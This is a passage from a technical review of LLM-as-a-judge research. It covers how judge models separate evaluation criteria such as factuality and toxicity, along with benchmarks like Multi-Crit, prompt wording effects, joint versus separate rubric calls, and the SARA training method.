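The judges responded to meaning, changing their verdicts nearly six times as often after a meaningful edit as after a harmless one. All seven were better at spotting wider claims than stronger ones, with an average R of 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. A factuality judge with this weakness would often accept a tentative finding stated as an established one.

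R varied widely between judges, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the least consistent when regrading the same material, with an agreement of 0.41 compared with at least 0.68 for the others. All seven judges are relatively small or cheap models, so the averages may well understate what the best current judges can do. The method also lowers R somewhat, because a judge's grade may shift in response to a change without crossing the cutoff.

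The study tests only one criterion, so it can't show whether judges confuse one criterion with another. It does show that a judge can ignore every irrelevant edit and still measure the criterion poorly.

Chen and colleagues also examined the labels that researchers use to check judges. They trained simple programs that saw only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public datasets of answer pairs, these programs picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. Some of a judge's agreement with people can therefore come from favouring answers with certain surface features.

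Pairs in which two criteria favor different answers remove much of this advantage. A rule such as "choose the longer answer" picks the same answer for both criteria, so it must get one of them wrong.

### Pairs with a different winner for each criterion

The two answers about winter form such a pair, with factuality and toxicity as the criteria. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a large text-only dataset of such pairs, using GPT-4 Turbo to generate the prompts, answers and criteria. In one example, a user wants an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the effect on the food industry. Each answer is better under a different criterion, so a judge that isn't given the criterion can only guess.

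GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 50.2% of the time without the criterion and 90.1% with it. Llama 3 70B Instruct improved from 51.6% to 92.5%. People who checked 100 of the examples agreed with the labels 97% of the time. So by 2024, good general-purpose models could follow a stated criterion in favourable conditions.

Pitis and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their way of avoiding ambiguous examples made the task rather easy. Neither answer was designed to be better overall, so there was probably little difference in general quality to bias the judge.

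The researchers ran a harder test on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, using pairs in which human votes showed a clear favourite. They told the judges that they were looking for bad examples and should give poor responses higher ratings. GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with the human votes 72.0% of the time. Fully reversing its preferences would have lowered agreement to 28.0%, but it fell only to 39.3%. Agreement for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell only from 72.7% to 69.8%. The instruction is strange, and a model may fail to follow it for reasons that would not apply to an ordinary criterion.

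*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found a similar effect with more natural criteria. It told Qwen3 models of several sizes which criterion to apply, and they were consistently less accurate when that criterion favoured the answer most people liked less.

Labels for separate criteria are not enough to test whether a judge can score them separately if the criteria never conflict. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrincipleBench, a set of 487 answer pairs with human labels on seven criteria, including accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition. In each pair, all three annotators agreed that one answer met the criterion and the other did not.

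The researchers tested reward models, which score answers for use in training. Their best model was shown the criterion and chose correctly 91.6% of the time. A comparison model that was shown no criterion and gave each answer one overall score reached 89.5%. On the accuracy criterion, the comparison model did slightly better, with 91.5% against 89.4%. An answer that fails one criterion is often worse in general, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a judge separates criteria.

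### Conflicting human preferences

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) combines human labels with conflicts between criteria. It builds on the datasets of Pitis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues but uses multimodal prompts, which ask about an image. It has 425 prompts, each with two answers, and 1,425 human judgments on individual criteria. Of the prompts, 299 are open-ended, such as requests to describe a photograph, and 126 are reasoning problems with a checkable answer.

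The open-ended criteria are completeness, use of visual details, factuality, creativity and clarity. The reasoning criteria are use of the image, logic, factuality, exploration of alternatives and conciseness. In 315 answer pairs, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. Such conflicts were especially common between exploration and conciseness, and between completeness and factuality, where describing more of a photograph gives an answer more chances to get something wrong.

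Nine doctoral students in computer science labelled the pairs on one criterion at a time. Three students judged each pair, and their average kappa was 0.718 for open-ended prompts and 0.805 for reasoning. The researchers discarded a judgment if two students chose different winners. These labels are therefore more reliable than most, though they reflect the views of a narrow group.

The researchers then gave each of the 25 models one criterion per request and told it to judge "strictly and exclusively" on that criterion, explaining its reasons before naming the better answer. They report accuracy on each criterion and three other metrics. Two criteria conflict when people preferred a different answer on each.

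*Pluralistic accuracy* is the share of answer pairs for which the judge gets every criterion right:

pluralistic accuracy = pairs with all criteria correct / all pairs

*Trade-off sensitivity* covers only answer pairs with at least one conflict. It is the share of them in which the judge also names different winners for two conflicting criteria, even if it gets them the wrong way round:

trade-off sensitivity = pairs where the judge separates a conflict / pairs with a conflict

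This is the same as the share of those pairs in which the judge does not name one winner for all criteria.

*Conflict matching rate* counts the conflicts themselves, and the judge must get both criteria right:

conflict matching rate = conflicts with both criteria correct / all conflicts

Suppose people and a judge compare answers A and B in two pairs. On toxicity, the winner is the less toxic answer.

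| | Factuality | Helpfulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, people | A | B | A |
| Pair 1, judge | A | A | A |
| Pair 2, people | A | B | B |
| Pair 2, judge | A | B | A |

The judge matches people on four of the six verdicts, so its criterion accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Its pluralistic accuracy is 0, because it makes a mistake in each pair. Its trade-off sensitivity is 1/2, because it picks the same winner on every criterion in pair 1 but different winners in pair 2.

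Each pair contains two conflicts. In pair 1, helpfulness conflicts with factuality and with toxicity, and the judge gets neither conflict right. In pair 2, factuality conflicts with helpfulness and with toxicity, and the judge gets only the conflict with helpfulness right. The conflict matching rate is 1/4. Tossing a coin for every verdict would also give 1/4 on average, so this judge resolves conflicts no better than chance despite an accuracy of 67%.

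### How well general-purpose models did

OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest pluralistic accuracy, getting every criterion right for 32.78% of open-ended pairs and 53.17% of reasoning pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second on open-ended prompts with 31.77%, and GPT-5 came second on reasoning with 45.24%. The strongest judges in the test date from 2025, so current models may do better.

These figures are low partly because the researchers selected difficult pairs. They removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in length and reasoning pairs in which only one answer was correct. They also removed every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about overall quality, then mainly kept pairs with conflicts. This makes the test of separation demanding, but judges would make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. The selection may also have put those three models at a disadvantage,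 since all three were among the judges tested.

Pluralistic accuracy also falls quickly as the number of criteria rises. On open-ended prompts, o4-mini was right on 69.7% of criteria, and each pair had an average of 3.3 labelled criteria. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all of a pair's criteria right about 30% of the time (0.697^3.3). The same calculation gives 49% for reasoning. Both figures are close to the real results, so the low pluralistic accuracy is roughly what independent mistakes would produce and isn't evidence that the judge mixes up the criteria.

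The conflict matching rate is more informative. If a judge's mistakes on different criteria were independent, this rate would be about the square of its criterion accuracy. A judge that tends to choose the same winner on every criterion would score lower.

| Judge and task | Criterion accuracy | Accuracy squared | Conflict matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, open-ended | 69.7% | 48.5% | 43.1% |
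| GPT-5, open-ended | 68.5% | 46.9% | 38.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B, open-ended | 53.8% | 28.9% | 14.8% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 77.4% | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B, reasoning | 62.6% | 39.2% | 38.1% |

On reasoning, all three judges come close to the figure expected if their mistakes were independent, so they show little sign of favouring the same answer regardless of the quality being judged. On open-ended prompts, all three fall short of that figure. The gap is moderate for o4-mini and large for MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B, a small open model that scores 14.8%, well below the 25% expected from coin tosses.

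Trade-off sensitivity shows the same pattern. Among open-ended pairs with a conflict between criteria, MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B picked different winners for different criteria in only 27.7%, and o4-mini did so in 64.6%. Choosing at random on three criteria would produce mixed verdicts 75% of the time. The judges saw each criterion in a separate request, so they can't have copied their verdict from one criterion to the next.

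The comparison with squared accuracy is rough, because accuracy varies between criteria and may be lower on pairs with conflicts. A judge might choose the same winner on every criterion because of a general impression of quality, but a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would do the same if the order stays fixed. In both cases, the separate verdicts give users less separate information than they appear to.

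GPT-4o's results show why it helps to report more than one metric. On reasoning pairs where the criteria conflicted, GPT-4o picked different winners for them 84.4% of the time, more often than any other model, but it got both sides of a conflict right only 55.2% of the time. The figures for o4-mini were 83.5% and 65.8%. GPT-4o often picked different winners for the criteria, but not the correct ones.

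No model was best on every criterion. On open-ended prompts, GPT-5 was the most accurate on factuality (75.7%) but reached only 58.6% on creativity, where GPT-4o led with 76.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy on factuality was 65.8%. A user who needs a factuality score is therefore better off comparing judges on factuality, since a ranking by average accuracy could favour the wrong one.

Some of the mistakes were random. When Xiong and colleagues ran o4-mini several times and took a majority vote on each criterion, its pluralistic accuracy rose from 32.78% to 37.12% on open-ended prompts and from 53.17% to 57.94% on reasoning. GPT-4o also improved, but the other models gained less consistently.

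Other mistakes probably occur because some criteria are hard to judge. The researchers compared model accuracy with human agreement on nine of the ten criteria, leaving out conciseness in reasoning because it depends largely on length. The best accuracy any proprietary model achieved on a criterion tended to be higher when the human annotators agreed more about it (r = .73). For open models, the relationship was weaker (r = .36) and could easily be due to chance.

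## Naming the criterion in the prompt

Xiong and colleagues named the criterion in every request, but many of their judges still picked the same winner on every criterion. Naming the criterion is still the way to steer a general-purpose judge that takes the least effort, because it needs no training and adds only a few words to each request. A judge prompt that names the criterion is called an adapted prompt.

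An adapted prompt can change a judge's verdicts, make them steadier, or make them more accurate. A judge that chose the polite answer about winter may choose the insulting one when the prompt names factuality as the criterion. A steadier judge gives the same score after someone fixes a typo in the prompt, and a more accurate one gives scores closer to trustworthy labels for that criterion. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, because a judge can switch from one wrong verdict to another or give the same wrong score every time.

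### What to add to the prompt

Developers have several ways of telling a judge what to score, and often combine them.

| Addition | Example for factuality |
|---|---|
| The bare term | "Rate the factuality of this answer." |
| A definition | "Factuality means that the answer's claims are true, even if no source is given." |
| A description of each score | "5: every claim is true. 3: the main claim is true but some details are wrong. 1: the main claim is false." |
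| An instruction to ignore everything else | "Consider only factuality. Disregard tone, length and layout." |
| Worked examples | An earlier answer, together with the score it deserved |
| Reasoning before the score | "List the claims and check each one. Then give a score." |

A definition is useful when the judge would otherwise interpret the criterion's name differently from the user. Descriptions of the scores and worked examples mainly show the judge how to use the scale, while the instruction to ignore everything else is meant to reduce criterion confusion. Reasoning gives the judge a chance to apply relevant knowledge, but none of these additions supplies knowledge it lacks. A judge that has wrongly learned that the Earth is farther from the Sun in the European winter will accept the polite answer under all six.

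A user can also hint at the criterion by describing a scenario. Pitis and colleagues' dataset includes one for each criterion. For the essay about pineapple on pizza, one scenario involves a high school student with a project for a nutrition class. Judges did better with the criterion itself than with the scenario, and better with the scenario than with a general profile of the user. Stating the criterion is therefore safer than letting the judge infer it.

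### Longer and shorter definitions

In their experiment with damaged texts, Hu and colleagues also varied the wording of the criteria. They wrote four descriptions of each criterion in addition to a default definition. For fluency, the bare version states only that fluency measures whether the text is fluent. The simplified version mentions grammatical, well-written sentences, and the detailed one adds a list of faults such as misspellings, tense errors and duplication. The fourth describes each score, from 5 for an entirely fluent text to 1 for meaningless fragments.

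GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically with all five versions. The drops in its scores after each kind of damage correlated highly between versions. Hu and colleagues infer that it relied mainly on the criterion's name, which had appeared often in its training data, and that their definitions added little to what it had already learned. The human annotators, who had little experience evaluating generated text, did judge differently when the definition changed.

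More detailed definitions still made scores fall further on the criteria that the damage was supposed to affect. Scores on different criteria were more alike when the prompt gave a shorter description or only the criterion's name. But the unwanted drops on unrelated criteria changed erratically with the level of detail, so longer definitions did not stop the judges from confusing criteria.

Definitions helped more when the term was uncommon. A detailed definition did change GPT-3.5's behaviour for criteria like "non-hallucination", which are less common than "fluency" in the literature on evaluating text. A developer probably gains most from defining a criterion that is specific to one product or policy.

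It is harder to get a judge to apply an unfamiliar meaning to a familiar word. Hu and colleagues also tried descriptions from published papers, including some that mix fluency with grammaticality. These descriptions changed which defects the human annotators counted against a text, and shifted the judge's assessments in the same direction, but by less. A judge given an unusual definition of toxicity will therefore probably follow it only partly.

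### Telling the judge to ignore everything else

Hu and colleagues tried to reduce criterion confusion by telling the judges to rely solely on the given criterion, but found only slight and unstable improvements. They then tried more elaborate methods. In one, the judge listed the problems relevant to the criterion and their severity before giving a score. In another, it checked its own evaluation against the criterion and wrote a corrected version. They also put definitions of the other criteria in the prompt as background. Each method helped to some degree, but none had a generally significant effect.

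Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge's default behaviour, because bad grammar and contradictions lowered the scores in much the same way whether the prompt left the criterion blank or named an unrelated one. The blank-criterion result is weak evidence by itself, since a judge given no criterion can only score general quality, and both flaws do make a text worse. The stronger evidence is that the pattern changed little when the prompt named a criterion. The judge seems to start from a default notion of quality, which the criterion adjusts but does not replace.

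These experiments mostly used GPT-3.5, and the instruction to ignore everything else may work better on newer models. But it is not enough even for some strong ones. Xiong and colleagues included it in every prompt, and o4-mini still chose the same response on every criterion in about a third of the open-ended pairs where the criteria favored different responses.

### Agreement with people, with and without the criterion

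If a judge starts from a default notion of quality, its scores should agree fairly well with human scores on a criterion the prompt doesn't name. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this on eight datasets with human scores on 34 criteria in total. In the generic prompt, they told the judge to rate the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). A second prompt added the name of the criterion, such as "logicality" for a short story. A third also defined the criterion and described each score, which for logicality ranged from a story full of absurd things to one that fully obeys common sense.

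The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores, averaged over the criteria.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Name of the criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .414 | .468 | .469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .269 | .310 | .313 |
| Llama 3 70B | .299 | .349 | .367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | .324 | .367 | .334 |
| Llama 3 8B | .256 | .294 | .352 |
| Mistral | .261 | .259 | .311 |
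| Average | .304 | .341 | .358 |

Naming the criterion added .037 on average, and the full rubric added another .017. The rubric barely helped GPT-4 Turbo, made Phi-3 worse and clearly helped only the two smallest models. This agrees with the finding that a judge relies mainly on the criterion's name.

The generic column matters more for anyone who wants separate scores. A judge that did not know the criterion reached 85% of the correlation it reached with the full rubric, since general quality predicts human scores on all the criteria to some extent. If a judge's "coherence" scores correlate at .4 with human coherence scores, a developer cannot tell from that correlation whether the judge used the criterion. An easy check is to run the same judge with a generic prompt. If agreement with the human scores hardly falls, the criterion was contributing little.

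The researchers also tried a measure with no prompt at all. They computed how predictable each answer was to the model, given only the task:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. Text that the model finds unsurprising has a low perplexity. For criteria concerned with the writing itself, such as fluency and readability, this measure correlated with human scores at .51, against .44 for prompted scores. So on these criteria, a number that cannot depend on the definition did better than a judge that had read it.

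The rubric was useful for some criteria, though the averages don't show it. On one dataset of stories, with unusual criteria, the correlation rose from .193 with the generic prompt to .273 with the name and .340 with the rubric. On step-by-step reasoning problems it rose from .294 to .349 and then .392. The largest gain was on harmlessness, from .486 to .749 and then .928. All the harmlessness figures may rest on a handful of answers, though, because perplexity correlated with the human harmlessness scores at exactly 1.000, and real ratings are too noisy for a perfect correlation unless there are very few of them.

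For some criteria, agreement with the human scores depended far more on the judge than on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for logical correctness correlated with the human scores at .68, but Llama 3 70B's correlated at only .34. Every judge except GPT-4 Turbo gave high scores to most of the incorrect solutions. Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that a judge must be able to solve a problem before it can grade the solution, and a better-worded prompt would not give it that ability.

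### One extra sentence

A more recent experiment found a clearer gain in accuracy from less text. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, each with one correct and three inferior answers. The judge scores each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and succeeds only if the correct answer gets the highest score outright.

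The benchmark's standard prompt lists general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity. Lail and Markham, of the company Composo AI, added one sentence about what matters in the category being judged. They finalized these sentences before collecting any data. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and its reasoning switched off, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7%.

| Category | Questions | Added sentence, in short | Change in accuracy (points) |
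|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 183 | Check the reasoning, the steps and the final answer | +12.0 |
| Safety | 441 | Check that the response refuses harmful requests | +3.3 |
| Factuality | 475 | Check for false or unsupported claims | within the margin of error (about ±4) |
| Focus | 495 | Check that the response addresses the question | within the margin of error (about ±4) |
| Precise instructions | 159 | Check every explicit constraint | −1.9, also within the margin of error |
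| All | 1,753 | | +3.0 |

Adding a sentence that names the criterion cost very little, since it took only a few more input tokens per request. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised accuracy to 81.5% but cost five times as much as the baseline. Doing both raised accuracy to 83.6%. Averaging removes much of the random variation in the scores, so the further gain of 2.1 points suggests that the sentence does more than reduce noise.

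Most of the gain from a single score may have come from breaking ties. The share of questions with a tie fell by 3.0 points, from 20.4% to 17.4%, and accuracy rose by the same amount. If these were ties for first place, the sentence helped the judge separate answers it had scored equally but did not change how often it chose a wrong answer outright, which was 7.9% of questions both before and after.

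The experiment also did not test single-criterion judging, because the new sentence was added to the list of general qualities instead of replacing it, and each question had only one correct answer, whatever the criterion. In the safety category, the sentence came close to describing what the benchmark counts as correct. Developers can use this technique if they know in advance what kind of question the judge will see, but the results do not show a reliable gain on factuality or that GPT-5.4 scored factuality separately from other qualities.

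### Reasoning and worked examples

Asking the judge to reason before scoring has generally worked better than lengthening the definition of the criterion. Hu and colleagues compared several types of prompt on the news summaries in SummEval, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Form of the reply | Average correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Score only | .40 |
| Score, then explanation | .45 |
| Analysis, then score | .52 |
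| Analysis, then score, with temperature 0 | .43 |
| Analysis, then score, with one worked example | .37 |
| Analysis, then score, with five worked examples | .49 |

Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. At 0, repeated runs give nearly the same analysis, and the correlation was only .43. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from averaging scores that follow different analyses.

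The correlation rose most for consistency with the source article, from .35 to .57, and only from .36 to .41 for fluency. This makes sense because a judge has to compare a summary with its source claim by claim to check consistency, but can see clumsy grammar at once.

Writing an analysis first did not confine the scores to the criterion, though, because the suspiciously similar scores on different criteria came from the analysis-first prompt.

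Worked examples did not help on average, and giving only one made results worse. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) describes a similar pattern in other early experiments, where asking the model for analysis or explanation raised its agreement with people but giving it one worked example did not. Hu and colleagues suggest that the confusion between criteria may explain the poor results with examples.

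In 2026, Lail and Markham found that accuracy improved slightly when they showed the judge one answer to a different question along with its score. An inferior answer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, and a correct one raised it to 72.4%. An example from a different category helped just as much as one from the same category, which suggests that the judge learned how to use the scale but nothing about the criterion. The benefit disappeared when they averaged eight scores.

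### Steadier scores

A judge whose score depends on a stray line break is hard to use, even if it is accurate on average. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* measured how trivial changes to the prompt affect the scores of seven judges. Each judge graded the same answers with every version of the prompt, where the changes were typos, added line breaks or a few words replaced with synonyms.

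From all these scores, a statistical model estimates the underlying quality of each answer. For each version of the prompt, the researchers calculated how widely the estimates vary among answers with the same score. They then compared this spread across the versions:

C_V = standard deviation of the spread across versions / average spread

A C_V of 0 means that a score groups the answers equally tightly in every version, and the study treats anything up to 0.10 as acceptable. A second measure, ρ, is the share of variation in the estimates that reflects differences between answers and not uncertainty about them:

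ρ = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty)

The researchers then gave the judges more detailed instructions for five criteria of conversational quality, such as naturalness and coherence. This lowered the average C_V for six of the judges from 0.23 to 0.16, and also asking them to reason first lowered it to 0.15. The drop was larger for GPT-4o on naturalness, from 0.28 to 0.10 with the detailed instructions and to 0.01 with reasoning added. For the seventh judge, GPT-4o-mini, adding the reasoning step raised the average from 0.15 to 0.33.

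Meanwhile, ρ barely changed, averaging 0.71 across the six judges with the original prompts, 0.71 with detailed instructions and 0.73 with reasoning. The researchers conclude that detailed instructions make a judge less sensitive to wording but do not fundamentally improve its ability to tell better answers from worse ones. Zhu objects that such statistics depend on how much the answers differ in quality, but this matters less here because the answers stayed the same. Changing the scale raised ρ more than changing the instructions did. Moving from three points to five raised it to 0.90 or above for all seven judges on three criteria, while seven points brought no consistent further gain.

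Neither measure uses human labels, so a judge that scored naturalness by reply length alone could do very well on both. Detailed instructions are still useful because they make scores steadier, but a developer who sees steadier scores after rewriting a prompt can't conclude that they are more accurate.

### Reversing the criterion

The most direct test of whether the prompt controls the verdict is to keep the answers the same and reverse the criterion. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* did this with 10,794 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o was shown both answers and wrote one set of criteria under which the first would win and another under which the second would. One set might favour detail and the other brevity. The correct verdict for each pair is therefore reversed between the two sets, so a judge that ignores the criteria will be right half the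 time.

GPT-4.1 chose correctly 91.96% of the time, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 90.1% on the synthetic pairs of Pitis and colleagues. On pairwise comparisons, then, a strong general-purpose judge usually changes its verdict when the criterion changes.

Both tests were fairly easy, however. GPT-4o could see both answers when it wrote the criteria, so the differences they describe are real and often easy to see. About half the criteria concerned content, a quarter style and an eighth structure. The researchers also left out questions that depend on technical accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about factuality.

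Changing the criterion can also nearly reverse a whole ranking. The researchers trained a small model to follow criteria as a judge, then used it to rank chatbots once for users who like long answers and once for users who like short ones. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

When Bagaria and colleagues reversed a criterion, their small judge changed its verdict on fewer than a third of the answers. But the judge graded one answer at a time, and an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. In a pairwise comparison, one answer has to win, so reversing the criterion normally reverses the winner. The gap between 92% and less than a third therefore reflects both the form of the test and the quality of the judges.

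Even strong judges have trouble applying a criterion that conflicts with their default notion of quality, as GPT-4 Turbo did when Pitis and colleagues told it to rate poor responses higher. The same default seen with the damaged texts seems to affect judgments here too. A judge asked for the more accurate of two answers will be less reliable when that answer is the insulting one than when it is the more pleasant one.

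A judge can follow a written criterion only if it has learned to use one. Many reward models have learned a single fixed preference from human votes. *RewardAnything* (2025) tested whether such models could follow stated principles and found that they often adapted poorly, even though some beat GPT and Gemini models on a standard preference benchmark. The researchers also trained a model to follow principles, and it performed about as well as GPT-4.1.

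### Obeying an explicit rule

When a judge's verdict conflicts with an instruction about criteria, the judge may have misread the answers or failed to apply the instruction. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by removing the answers. The judge received only a list of results on five criteria, each marked as better for A, better for B or the same. Under the prompt's rule, which covered every case, the judge had to choose an answer that was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, call the answers equal if every result was the same, and otherwise reply that the winner was undetermined. The rule explicitly banned weighting the criteria or going by the majority.

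Six open-weight judges, run without a reasoning step, made no mistakes on the 2,566 lists with a clear winner or the 289 with complete equality. On the 1,345 lists with a conflict, they often named a winner anyway: Mistral-Small-24B did so 9% of the time and GLM-4-9B 81%. When the researchers swapped the labels A and B, the judges chose the same underlying answer in 577 cases, always the one the banned majority rule would give.

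With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicting lists. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and EXAONE-4.0-32B, were among the six that had failed without reasoning. Telling a judge to consider only one criterion may therefore work better with today's reasoning models than it did with GPT-3.5.

The violations returned when judges compared real answers instead of the lists. Pan and colleagues gave four reasoning judges the same type of rule, along with pairs of answers for which four human raters had agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, and one open-weight judge did so in 25 of 29. A judge that rates one answer higher on every criterion follows the rule by choosing it, so in some of these trials the judge probably disagreed with the raters about the individual criteria. For reasoning judges, scoring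 each criterion from the text now looks harder than following the instruction about what to do with the scores.

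## One criterion per request, or all at once

A developer can also try to keep criteria separate by putting only one in each request. The judge then reads the same answer several times and scores a different criterion each time. A joint call returns all the scores in one reply and is cheaper. Separate calls seem to make a judge's scores on different criteria less alike, but it is much less clear that they make the scores more accurate.

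### How one verdict can affect the next

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written. Suppose a joint call has the judge score toxicity and then factuality, and the answer is the correct but insulting one about winter. When the judge scores factuality, its verdict of "toxic" is already part of the text. If that verdict lowers the factuality score, it has acted as an anchor.

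Anchoring would make the order of the criteria matter, since a toxicity verdict can't influence a factuality score that comes before it. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues from the same year that found the order of the criteria affects scores in joint calls.

Separate requests rule out both effects, because no request includes the judge's verdicts on the other criteria. They offer less protection against a general impression of the answer influencing every score. The insulting answer appears in every request, so the insult can lower its score on every criterion. Xiong and colleagues used a separate request for each criterion, and many of their judges still tended to pick the same winner on all of them.

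Scoring all the criteria in one request may have an advantage. If the prompt lists toxicity as a separate criterion, the judge can record an insult there and may be less likely to lower the factuality score because of it.

### Rubric interference

A study from Peking University and Tencent, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), defines what an ideal joint call would do. Let c be the conversation under evaluation, R a list of rubric items and r one item on the list. M(c, R)[r] is the judge's verdict on r when the whole list is in the request. The ideal judge satisfies

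M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two lists R and R′ that contain r. In words, the verdict on an item should not depend on which other items are in the request, or on their order. Rubric interference is any violation of this rule.

The researchers use four operations to test for interference. Expansion compares the verdict on an item sent alone with the verdict on the same item sent in the full list. Subsetting compares a short list with a longer list that contains it. Reordering shuffles the items, and noise injection adds items from unrelated conversations.

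They applied these tests to four open models on three datasets. HealthBench has yes/no items about health conversations, ResearchQA has items about scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, and FLASK has three fixed skills scored from 1 to 5. Each request had at most ten items.

On HealthBench, the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, evaluated items both together and one at a time, and the two sets of verdicts matched on every item for only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain the difference, because every judge agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the evaluations with different random seeds.

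The 36% figure overstates the problem because a single changed verdict makes a whole conversation fail. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of individual items, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 98%. The test also used only about 50 HealthBench conversations.

The study's results for shorter lists show how much of the effect comes from counting whole conversations. The last column is the expected match rate if each verdict changed independently of the others.

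| Items in the joint call | Same verdict, per item | Same verdict on all items | Expected if changes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 35.0% | 37.3% |

On these yes/no items, nearly all the interference appeared as soon as the request had a second item. Graded scores were less stable. Only 72.0% of Qwen3-32B's ResearchQA scores stayed the same, and the average change rose from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. On FLASK, 70.1% stayed the same, even though each request had only three items.

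Reordering the items changed 10% of Qwen3-32B's HealthBench verdicts and adding irrelevant items changed 11%, about as many as moving from separate calls to a joint call. This suggests that many of the changed verdicts were borderline and that almost any change to the prompt could have changed them. A useful control would be to reword the prompt for a single item and count how many verdicts change.

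Reasoning before answering did not make Qwen3-14B's joint and separate scores agree more often on ResearchQA. They matched completely for 23% of answers in its ordinary mode and 22% in its reasoning mode.

Interference also differs from halo because it can push two scores apart, whereas halo would pull them together. In one FLASK example, the task was to fill in a blank with a term from business ethics, and the answer was plausible but cited no source. In separate calls, Qwen3-14B gave it 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality. In a joint call, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The explanation for the separate factuality score described the concept as accurate, while the one in the joint call described it only as plausible and stressed that the answer gave no evidence.

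### Training a judge to ignore the other items

The study's remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to write about each item in a joint call as it would if that item had its own call. The judge learns from a copy of itself, so the training needs no human labels.

1. The judge being trained, called the student, evaluates an answer against the whole list of items.
2. A program splits the reply into an analysis of each item and the remaining text, which includes the verdicts and the formatting.
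3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads each analysis with only the relevant item in its prompt. At every position in the analysis, it gives a probability for each possible next token.
4. The training adjusts the student so that its own probabilities, computed with the whole list in the prompt, move closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights then move 0.1% of the way towards the student's. This slow update keeps the target stable.

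The loss for the analyses is

L_distill = (1/|A|) × Σ D(pₜ, qₜ)

where A is the set of token positions in the analyses, and pₜ and qₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at position t. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A second loss, L_preserve, compares student and teacher on the remaining text, this time with the whole list in both prompts. The total is

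L = L_distill + 0.4 × L_preserve

Without the second loss, the model stopped producing usable output within tens of training steps. SARA changes the analysis, and the verdict is supposed to change as a result. It never trains the student directly on the verdicts from separate calls, because the verdicts fall under the second loss. The researchers also shuffle the items at every step and sometimes add irrelevant ones.

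The table shows how often joint and separate verdicts matched on every item, before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

SARA helped most with graded scores and did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. Some of the improvement carried over to new material. After training on ResearchQA alone, Qwen3-14B gave the same score on 82.0% of FLASK items, up from 72.2%.

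The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text. In ten ResearchQA examples, when Qwen3-14B analysed the second item, 17% of its measured attention went to its analysis of the first. After training, this fell to 5%. The result fits anchoring, but attention shows only which text the model drew on, not whether that text changed the verdict.

A simpler method worked about as well. The researchers joined the outputs of separate calls into one long reply and trained the model to reproduce it. On ResearchQA, this gave a complete match for 54% of answers, against 52% with SARA. SARA kept the judge's scores closer to those of the original model, leaving 92.5% of separate scores unchanged, against 89.2% with the simpler method.

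### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

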